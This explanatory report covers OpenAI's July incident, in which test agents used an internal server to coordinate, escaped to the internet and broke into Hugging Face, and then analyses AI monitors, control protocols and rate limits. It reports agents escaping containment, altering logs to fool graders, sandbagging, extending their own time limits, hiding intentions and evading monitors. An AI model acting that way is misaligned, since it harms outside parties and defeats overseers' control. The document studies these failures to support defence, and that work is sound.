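The agents that broke out of OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July were not supposed to have direct internet access, though OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agents shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it first as a message board and later to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they guessed that it might have the answers to their test.

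The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
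| July 4 to 6 | Overloaded the package server, which failed | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control, rebuilt the server and blocked the known routes |
| July 7 to 8 | Reached the internet by a new route | OpenAI had resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert |

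The break-in was fast. The agents first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on July 11. They had a key to the company's code repositories within three and a half hours, and a key to its private network after a little over four. They went on to run code on 41 servers and download four private repositories. Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

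The first signs of the problem appeared more than six weeks before the July 11 break-in, and the June 27 alert came two weeks before it, so people had time to respond before they needed to act quickly. The agents' speed explains how they did so much once they were inside, but not why nobody had stopped them by then. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI itself said that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

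### Where the time went

On June 27, monitoring software detected the problem. The on-call staff correctly worked out that agents in the hacking test were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They knew the main facts and decided to let the test continue, so a faster alarm or a better stop button would have made no difference.

The nature of the test probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into computer systems, so an alert that looked like a break-in could pass for a sign that the test was working. To recognize the problem, the staff would have had to ask whether the agents were attacking the right computers. That question is more obvious in hindsight than it was to someone who had just found an innocent-looking explanation for the alert.

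On July 5 the difficulty was escalation, or passing a problem to people with the authority and expertise to deal with it. The responders who investigated the failed server did careful security work and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. But according to OpenAI, the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response, although the on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

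OpenAI repaired the server and put the same kind of agents back to work on it. Some of them used a model that OpenAI had been training while the message board was open. The agents still had test questions they couldn't answer legitimately, so they had a reason to look for a way out. They were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming, and had a new message board later on July 8.

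OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue a goal by means their developers didn't intend. Treating an incident as a security issue means finding and closing the hole an intruder used. But if the intruder is the company's own software, working on a task the company set, it will keep looking for other holes, so somebody has to stop or change the task.

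When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous agents had attacked it, OpenAI still hadn't realized that the agents were its own. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies worked it out on July 20, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked for help cancelling them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

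On July 19, responders took more than five hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests, and the agents gained more access in that time. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 16:00 they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. An agent solved one of its assigned challenges at 17:34, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

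Weekends may have caused some of the delay, because agents keep working when offices are nearly empty. June 27 was a Saturday, the server failed late on the July 4 holiday, the break-in began on a Saturday, and July 19 was a Sunday. But nobody stopped the agents on Tuesday, May 26, either.

A harsher explanation is that managers put release schedules ahead of monitoring. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a *New York Times* investigation by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. According to the summary, two employees emailed executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, blames greed and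 wants the management replaced.

Those emails concerned monitoring in general, so they don't establish why the on-call staff let one particular test run on. But commercial pressure can contribute to an honest misunderstanding. When everyone knows that the tests are behind schedule, people are glad to interpret an ambiguous alert as "this is only the test", and anyone who wants to stop the run has to justify stopping it.

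### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) dates the detection to earlier that week, so the company knew of the attack within about five days of its start. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice any of its agents' activity, and one more day to connect it with Hugging Face.

The attack was hard to detect because each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold at which staff would escalate it, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Hugging Face used a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and the combination of many weak signals revealed the attack. In Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face describes having to connect thousands of such events "while the agent continued testing new paths".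 It then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days needed with the usual methods.

Hugging Face was still too late to stop the agents from copying its code. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had much better information than Hugging Face, since it could read the agents' messages and reasoning. But Hugging Face had an easier judgment to make, because a stranger running commands on a company's servers is an intruder, and its staff didn't have to wonder whether the activity was part of an approved experiment. By June, OpenAI's staff had already found the message board, so more data would have helped little, and they needed a rule about what to do next.

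### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI set out such a rule in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

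The rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs in which the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. OpenAI extended the monitoring of the more capable Astra models to every use in which they have tools.

The change in what happens by default matters more than the 30-minute limit. In June, the test continued because nobody had decided that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, it would continue only if somebody could show that the alarm was false. Staff confirmed that agents were scanning the network, as the June 27 alarm had indicated, so the rule would have required a pause if the system had given that alert its highest priority.

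If staff had applied the rule from the moment of the alert on July 19, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule allows a total of one hour for detection and then judgement, which would also have been fast enough on July 11. An hour after the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face, they were still about two and a half hours from getting the key to its code. The rule would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

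The rule depends on how the system grades an alert, because only the most severe alerts lead to a page at any hour. A network scan during a hacking test might not be graded that severely. OpenAI is therefore drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which fit what its staff saw in May. It also plans to specify who may decide to pause an activity or isolate a system, so that responders don't have to work this out during an incident.

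False alarms could weaken the rule. Someone woken by nine false alarms will be inclined to call the tenth false too, which is a form of approval fatigue. The word "conclusively" is meant to prevent this, but the people who judge what is conclusive may be tired, and their colleagues may want the run to finish. Even so, pausing is the better default for a test. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time and delays a result, while a mistaken decision to continue can harm people outside the company who never agreed to take part. The balance is different for an agent that runs a hospital's appointments, because pausing it also does harm.

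OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier page helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody did. OpenAI is also building a system that automatically ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond quickly. That would help on a night when everyone is asleep, but not if someone answered promptly, investigated, and advised that the test could continue.

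## Can automated monitors intervene in time?

Automated monitors can check an agent's actions much faster than people can, and they don't get tired. A monitor is usually a second language model that reads the agent's actions and judges whether they are dangerous. If the harness waits for that judgement before it carries out an action, the monitor can prevent harm that happens too fast for a person to stop, such as the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. But the monitor has to recognise the danger. In tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, the monitors in their coding agents caught between 83% and 99% of dangerous actions. An outside stress test of Anthropic's monitor found that it caught only 19%.

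### Checking before or after the action

A synchronous monitor is an approval gate with a program in place of the person. In the folder example, it would work like this:

1. The model issues a tool call to delete "thesis final (1)". The harness holds the call instead of running it.
2. The harness compares the call with a list of harmless ones. Listing files would go straight through, but deleting one needs a check.
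3. The harness sends the monitor the user's request, the agent's earlier tool calls and the proposed deletion, with instructions on what to block.
4. The monitor answers "block", because the user asked for a tidy folder and never mentioned deleting anything.
5. The harness gives the agent this refusal as the result of its tool call. The agent tries something else, such as moving the file to a folder called "Duplicates".

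An asynchronous monitor lets the agent carry on:

1. The harness runs each tool call at once and records it in a log.
2. Every few minutes, or when the session ends, other software sends the log to the monitor.
3. The monitor grades how serious any suspicious behaviour is.
4. If the grade is high enough, the software alerts a person.
5. That person investigates and decides whether to stop the agent.

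The thesis is gone before the second of these steps. Asynchronous monitoring works better for harm that builds up slowly, such as a run of bad refunds, and for a series of steps that each look harmless, because the monitor can read the whole trajectory at once. Nobody is waiting for its answer, so the developer can also use a slower, more capable model.

Either monitor can receive the agent's tool calls, their results, its messages to the user and its written reasoning. More material gives the monitor more clues, but it takes longer to read and gives the agent, or anyone who has planted text on a web page, more chances to mislead the monitor.

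### What the checks cost in time

Suppose a synchronous monitor takes half a second to check each tool call. Over 1,000 calls, it adds 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. An agent making 20 calls a minute would take 50 minutes without the checks, so they lengthen the job by a sixth. A monitor that reasoned for five seconds about each call would add 83 minutes and more than double the total time.

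Checking only the risky calls avoids most of this delay. In one sample of OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, 7.2% of actions needed a check. At that rate, the half-second monitor would add 36 seconds to the job.

An asynchronous monitor adds no delay, but the agent keeps working until somebody responds. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive, an agent making 20 calls a minute will have made 600 more calls by then.

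### Why most alerts are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, 100 will be harmful, and the monitor will catch 90 of them. It will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 111 false alerts for each true one. A person who spent two minutes on each alert would need almost four hours to find each harmful action.

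Better detection would hardly help, since a monitor that caught every harmful action would still raise 100 false alerts for each true one. The developer has to reduce the false alerts. Two common ways are to sort actions by risk and let fixed rules approve the harmless ones without the monitor, and to send whatever the monitor flags to a second, slower check. The table is based on the assumptions that the rules clear 92.8% of actions, all of them harmless, and that the second check dismisses 95% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones.

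| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alerts per million actions | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks every action | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| Rules clear the low-risk actions first | 90 | 719 | 8 |
| Rules first, then the monitor, then a second check | 81 | 36 | 0.4 |

The second check makes the alerts believable but causes nine more actions to be missed. The rules appear to have no such drawback in the table only because they are assumed never to let a harmful action through.

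The results also depend on how common the bad behaviour is. METR (2025) tested monitors that read whole runs and looked for cheating or deliberate underperformance. The best caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. Gray Swan found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 4% of runs in scenarios built to test for cheating. At that rate, such a monitor would raise roughly four false alerts for every three true ones. If only one run in 10,000 were bad, it would raise more than 550 false alerts for each true one.

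Developers sometimes accept weaker detection to make a monitor faster and reduce false alarms. OpenAI did so when it trained a model to review code, because people stop using a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode, the synchronous monitor in Claude Code, became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor first sorts tool calls by risk. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them and restore earlier versions. The monitor checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and requests to launch more agents.

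Users can write their own rules for what to allow, but Claude Code's auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The monitor works in two stages. The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first result is "block", and it reasons about the same material before deciding.

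Anthropic's monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because a plausible excuse, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", could persuade the monitor. It removes tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. Without those results, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor was worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

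Monitoring is also harder when one agent launches another, because the second agent's orders come from the first but look to a monitor like the user's. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent assigns it. Once the second agent reports back, auto mode checks everything that agent did.

Anthropic measured the monitor's false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and its misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The quick first stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the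 PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not given permission to overwrite the project's history.

At those rates, if one call in 10,000 were dangerous, auto mode would block about 48 harmless calls for each dangerous one it stopped. That ratio would be unworkable if a person had to review every block. But a blocked agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to just one retry. The harness prompts the user only after repeated blocks.

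Anthropic concedes that a 17% miss rate is arguably worse than careful approval by hand, but few people are that careful. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks and answered permission prompts, one of which researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed level. People might do better at work, because the testers had no project of their own at stake.

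Having those testers review the commands that auto mode let through would have helped very little. They refused only six of those 116 commands, so together they and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of all the commands. The testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the others, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to recognise.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test. It used 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much an action would affect and how risky the environment was. Of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, auto mode blocked 27, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions.

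The figures imply that the monitor never received 51 of the 115 actions it missed, because the rules had classed them as low-risk. These were probably edits to files inside the project. Such an edit can be serious if the file controls a live system, so letting these edits skip the monitor carried a risk. Even among the actions the monitor did check, it missed 70%. The miss rate should be lower in ordinary use, because the scenarios deliberately tested the limits of the agent's authority, but the result shows how much a miss rate depends on the cases tested.

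### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It must ask permission to do anything outside the sandbox, such as use the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user.

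In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox, where nothing needed approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have received 720 approval prompts.

Trębacz and colleagues tested detection mostly on artificial cases because dangerous actions are scarce in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In cases of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, it denied 99.3% of attempts to steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code. Counting deletions and tampering lowers that rate to 90.2%, but OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

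In a third test, auto-review scored 96.1%, but it got credit for a trajectory if it would have rejected at least one action in it. This standard is generous because a monitor that caught only two-thirds of harmful actions would score 96% on trajectories that each contained three, if its misses were independent. By the time the monitor caught one harmful action, another might already have done the damage.

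Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. Not all of the other 0.9% were false alarms, because users approve some requests they shouldn't.

An outside evaluation produced a weaker result on prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each on both companies' agents. With no monitor, 19.03% of the attacks on Codex succeeded, and with auto-review 5.83% did, so the monitor stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. None succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without the monitor, so that result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The attacks took place through a browser, and OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

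Auto-review does not check commands that can run inside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's user guide *Auto-review*. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent with a hidden aim could therefore pursue it inside the sandbox, or write a request that looks harmless. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well.

### Monitoring written reasoning

An agent's reasoning can reveal what it intends before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. METR found access to reasoning especially important for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Without that access, a deliberate failure can look identical to a genuine one.

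In OpenAI's July incident, some agents tried to fool the automatic grader by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs, and they wrote openly in their reasoning that they were doing so. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors received.

That frankness may not last if developers penalise models for what their reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" failed to stop most of its misbehaviour and taught it to hide its intentions. A developer who wants to keep using reasoning as evidence therefore has to avoid such penalties. Auto mode's monitor never reads the reasoning, so it offers some protection if the reasoning becomes misleading. A monitor that does read the reasoning can catch a misbehaving agent whose actions all look innocent.

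OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents this way. IT Brief Australia reports that in five months the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff testing the monitor. It raised no real alerts at the highest severity. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, few enough for a security team to handle.

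The monitor flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, but employees report only what they notice, so the number of incidents it missed is harder to estimate. It checked actions after they happened, though OpenAI hopes a faster version could check them beforehand.

This monitoring did not prevent the July incident because, OpenAI says, it had focused on employees' coding agents rather than research and testing. OpenAI has since revised the system and says the new version would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the incident's runs that OpenAI tested.

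These results are weaker than they appear, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. It says it improved its reviews of past runs at recognising this behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". It doesn't say that it tuned the live monitor on the same examples, but the people who revised that monitor knew about the message board and the package server. The next group of agents may use neither, and we can learn little from these results about how well the monitor would catch them.

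The claim also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that paged the team every hour would also have warned of the break-in. Better evidence would come from running the unchanged monitor on incidents its developers had never seen and counting its false pages over the same weeks.

Anthropic's work with the safety company Apollo Research comes closer to this. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode against them. Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to new attacks, although these were also artificial.

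A monitor also has to receive the agent's actions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that outside evaluators found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitor, and Cross (2026) adds in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* that one could have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

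### Monitoring a thousand agents

Synchronous and asynchronous monitors can work together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, without a researcher directing them. A synchronous classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, including edits that auto mode normally lets through. An asynchronous monitor also reviewed each of the team's actions.

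A rough estimate shows why people couldn't have done this. If each agent made two tool calls a minute, the team made about 3.4 million. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would have blocked about 13,800 harmless calls, or eight a minute for more than a day. The agents could have retried that many calls, but a person could not have answered that many prompts carefully. At half a second per call, the classifier would have added one second to each minute of an agent's work. Because the agents worked in parallel, the whole run would have taken only about half an hour longer.

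The misses add up in the same way. If one call in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier missed 17% of those, nearly 60 harmful calls would have gone through. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without internet access, so a missed call could do much less damage than on an ordinary computer.

### When the monitor makes the same mistake as the agent

A monitor built on a language model can err by chance, just as an agent can. A more serious problem is that it may err on the same actions as the agent it checks. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent proposes is harmful, and the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If its misses are independent of the agent's errors, one harmful action gets through per 10,000 proposed. But an agent often proposes a harmful action because it has misjudged it as harmless, and the monitor may misjudge it for the same reason. If the monitor therefore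 misses 80% of the harmful actions the agent proposes, eight get through per 10,000, compared with ten if there were no monitor.

Tests on invented cases can hide errors that the monitor shares with the agent, because no agent misjudged those cases beforehand. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, but 17% of the actions in which real agents had overstepped their instructions. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so shared errors are only one possible explanation for the difference.

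Vaughan (2026), a programmer who writes about Codex, points out that auto-review belongs to the same model family as the agent it reviews. He cites data on GitHub code reviews suggesting that AI reviewers make fewer comments on code from their own company's product. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed faults, and reviewing code is a different job from approving a command.

Using the same model as both agent and monitor can still be useful because the jobs differ. The agent is trying to finish a task, so it tends to treat restrictions as obstacles, while the monitor only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. In auto mode, one Claude model checks another, and the monitor caught 83% of the real cases.

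A monitor from another company should share fewer of the agent's errors, but it will probably share some. Models from several companies failed the same easy question in the tests by Kelly and colleagues. A developer would have to measure the overlap by collecting harmful actions the agent has actually proposed and checking how many the monitor misses.

If an action can be defined exactly, a fixed rule can block it however persuasive the agent's reasoning is. For example, a rule can refuse every request to delete a live database. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft took this approach with an agent that looks after cloud systems, by "moving control out of the model and into the runtime around it".

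Some rules that look fixed still depend on a model's judgement. Auto mode has "hard denies", which forbid things like sending secrets to outsiders even if the user asks. But the monitor has to recognise that a command would send a secret, and it can get that wrong. A rule that blocks all connections to outside addresses doesn't need that judgement, but it also blocks harmless ones.

People can audit the monitor, but this gets harder as AI takes over more of the checking. In a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight once developers hand it to AI systems.

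Reading a random sample of the actions a monitor allowed is a poor way to audit the monitor. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 10% of those, only about one allowed action in 100,000 is harmful. An auditor who read 1,000 allowed actions would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one.

Planting harmful actions works much better, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with the testers. The auditor inserts a dangerous command into a real session, records the monitor's output and makes sure the command never runs. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 300 varied planted commands probably misses fewer than 1% of commands like them. Some of the plants should be mistakes the agent has made, since its monitor is most likely to share those.

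## What do rate limits and automatic cut-offs achieve?

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time, so it also caps how many harmful ones can go through before somebody responds. It does this without having to recognise harmful actions, as a monitor must before it can block them. It doesn't help when a single permitted action does all the damage, and a limit tight enough to prevent serious harm may make the agent too slow to be worth using.

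### The token bucket

Engineers usually limit a rate with the token bucket, an algorithm common in computer networks. Its tokens are permits to act, unrelated to a language model's text tokens. Suppose a harness limits deletions with a bucket that holds up to five tokens.

1. The bucket starts full.
2. Each deletion uses up one token.
3. The harness adds a token every minute, unless the bucket is already full.
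4. If the agent tries to delete something when the bucket is empty, the harness makes it wait or refuses.

The agent can delete five files in quick succession after a quiet period, but the rate limit stops it from continuing at that pace. A flat limit of one deletion a minute would allow nearly as many deletions over a day, but it would delay a user who wants three files deleted immediately.

The algorithm guarantees a maximum. If the bucket holds b tokens and gains r tokens a minute, then in any period of T minutes

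actions ≤ b + rT

A token bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at a rate of r, and each action uses one token. The bucket starts any period of length T with at most b tokens and gains at most rT during it, so the agent can take at most b + rT actions in that period. This limit applies to every period of that length, including the worst 15 minutes of the year. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) sets essentially the same limit for data sent over the internet.

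*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, describes three ways to handle traffic that exceeds the limit: delay it, drop it, or mark it and let it through. Marking an agent's action would only raise an alert, and the action would still go ahead. Dropping the action would stop it, but the agent may then try an equivalent one, such as overwriting a file it can't delete, so equivalent actions should count toward the same limit.

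The textbook also describes limits based on size, where each byte of data uses one token. For an agent, the equivalent is one token for each file. The script that deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds was a single tool call, so a limit on tool calls would have let it run, whereas a limit on files would have stopped it after the first few. But the harness often can't determine how many files a script will delete, so the file system or storage service, where the deletions happen, has to enforce the limit.

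### Choosing the numbers

The guarantee becomes a design rule if T is a realistic response time and L is the largest number of harmful actions the organisation can tolerate. The developer chooses b and r so that

b + rT ≤ L

Suppose a company could cope with losing 20 files, its staff need 15 minutes to respond, and it wants to allow bursts of five deletions. That leaves 15 deletions to spread over 15 minutes, so the rate r is one a minute. Without a limit, an agent making 20 deletions a minute would delete 300 files in that time.

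The table shows how the response time affects a legitimate job of 200 deletions, which the unrestricted agent would finish in ten minutes. The tolerable loss stays at 20 files and the burst at five.

| Response time | Deletions allowed after the burst | Time for 200 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15 a minute | 13 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3 a minute | 65 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 1 a minute | 3¼ hours |
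| 1 hour | 1 every 4 minutes | 13 hours |
| 8 hours (overnight) | 1 every 32 minutes | more than 4 days |

A company that responds faster can therefore let its agents work faster. The limit can itself speed up the response if the harness alerts somebody when an agent hits it, because the company then doesn't have to wait for a customer to complain. An agent making 20 deletions a minute would hit the limit within 15 seconds.

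A limit that suits a 15-minute emergency may be too loose for a whole day, because one deletion a minute adds up to more than 1,400 in 24 hours. The textbook suggests combining two buckets, one for short bursts and one for the long-term average. A second bucket that holds 30 tokens and gains 30 a day would cap deletions at 60 in any 24 hours, without changing what the agent can do in the first 15 minutes.

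### Caps on spending, parallel agents and run length

Budgets limit totals instead of rates. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud servers, gives each agent and session separate budgets for tool calls, changes in a given period, model tokens and spending. The budgets need to be separate because an agent can spend a lot of money without changing anything, or delete a database at almost no cost. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds a budget for the risk that a change will break a rule, which is harder to enforce because somebody has to estimate that risk.

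Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from public reports on 21 software frameworks. The typical danger Khan describes is an agent that retries a failing step, at a few cents a time, until it has spent thousands of dollars. The catalogue shows that overruns happen in many frameworks but not how often, because Khan searched specifically for failures.

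Many spending limits act slightly too late. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a cut-off at 5, 10 or 50 cents, depending on how strict the user wants to be. The cut-off blocks later calls to the model, but the call that crosses the threshold has already cost money. To prevent this, the harness can reserve the most a call could cost before making it, then release the unused amount. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so it could refuse calls the budget would have covered. The method is also unreliable for models that reason at length, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning beyond the limit the harness set.

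Agents working in parallel can overspend a shared budget even if each one checks it. Suppose two subagents (agents launched by another agent) both see that $1 is left, and each spends 80 cents, for a total of $1.60. In Khan's experiment, subagents that shared a budget this way overspent in all 30 trials. When the software locked the budget so that only one subagent at a time could check it and deduct from it, they did not overspend in any of the 30 trials.

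Rate limits have a similar problem. If 256 agents each have their own copy of the bucket from the deletion example, together they can delete 5,120 files in 15 minutes. To keep the total at 20, they must share one bucket. A cap on how many agents run at once also helps, but the system also needs a cap on the total number launched. Otherwise, an agent could start a new subagent each time one finished. Both caps must count any subagents that keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped.

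Run-length caps stop agents that are making no progress. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cap the number of model calls and tool calls, the time each call may take and the length of the whole run. They want to stop attackers from wasting a company's money by feeding its agents false error messages that make them keep retrying. Unlimited retries would help the attacker, but stopping at the first fault would throw away useful work, so their system gives each part of a task a one-time token budget and lets interrupted work draw on a small reserve shared by the whole run. The agent can't refill the budget or the reserve by starting again or changing its plan. It also must not be able to change the software that enforces the budget, since Sakana's AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit.

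A generous spending cap interrupts very little useful work. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports the cost of running Codex with GPT-5.4 at three levels of reasoning effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 4 of 240 runs cost more than $5, and the most expensive cost $12.66. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, none of 900 runs cost more than $4.16. A $15 cap would have stopped none of these runs. It would have stopped a retry loop long before the bill reached thousands of dollars, but it wouldn't have protected anyone's files.

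### Waiting periods

A rate limit has to allow at least one action, and one may be enough to do serious harm. A waiting period delays the action after the agent requests it, so that somebody can cancel it. If the wait is longer than the time people take to respond, the harm never happens. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours.

A waiting period works only if somebody learns about the request. The notice should go to a person through a channel the agent can't alter, because an agent that manages an inbox might archive the warning. The wait should also cover the hours when nobody is at work. A 48-hour wait that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday. If nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the wait needs to last at least 63 hours.

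A waiting period interrupts people less than an approval gate, because the action goes ahead unless someone objects. For the same reason, it offers less protection when nobody reads the notice. A company could use a waiting period for deleting old backups and require approval for deleting a live database.

Waiting periods work well for deletions because keeping data for two more days usually costs little. A payment to a supplier can often wait an hour, and an email to a customer a few minutes. But an agent that is locking an intruder out of a network has to act at once. A delay can also hold up other work, for example if the agent has to delete a database before it can create another with the same name.

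### Circuit breakers

A rate limit slows an agent, while a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement crosses a threshold. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a breaker that trips if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same component, is repeatedly refused permission, or makes a change that doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. The breaker then hands the problem to a person. It is meant to stop runaway loops, which the paper treats as the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

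Other circuit breakers detect sudden growth. *Persistent Billable State* measures how much the text sent to the model grows from one turn to the next. A large jump can mean that a tool has returned an enormous result, which will then add to the cost of every later step because the model has to reread it.

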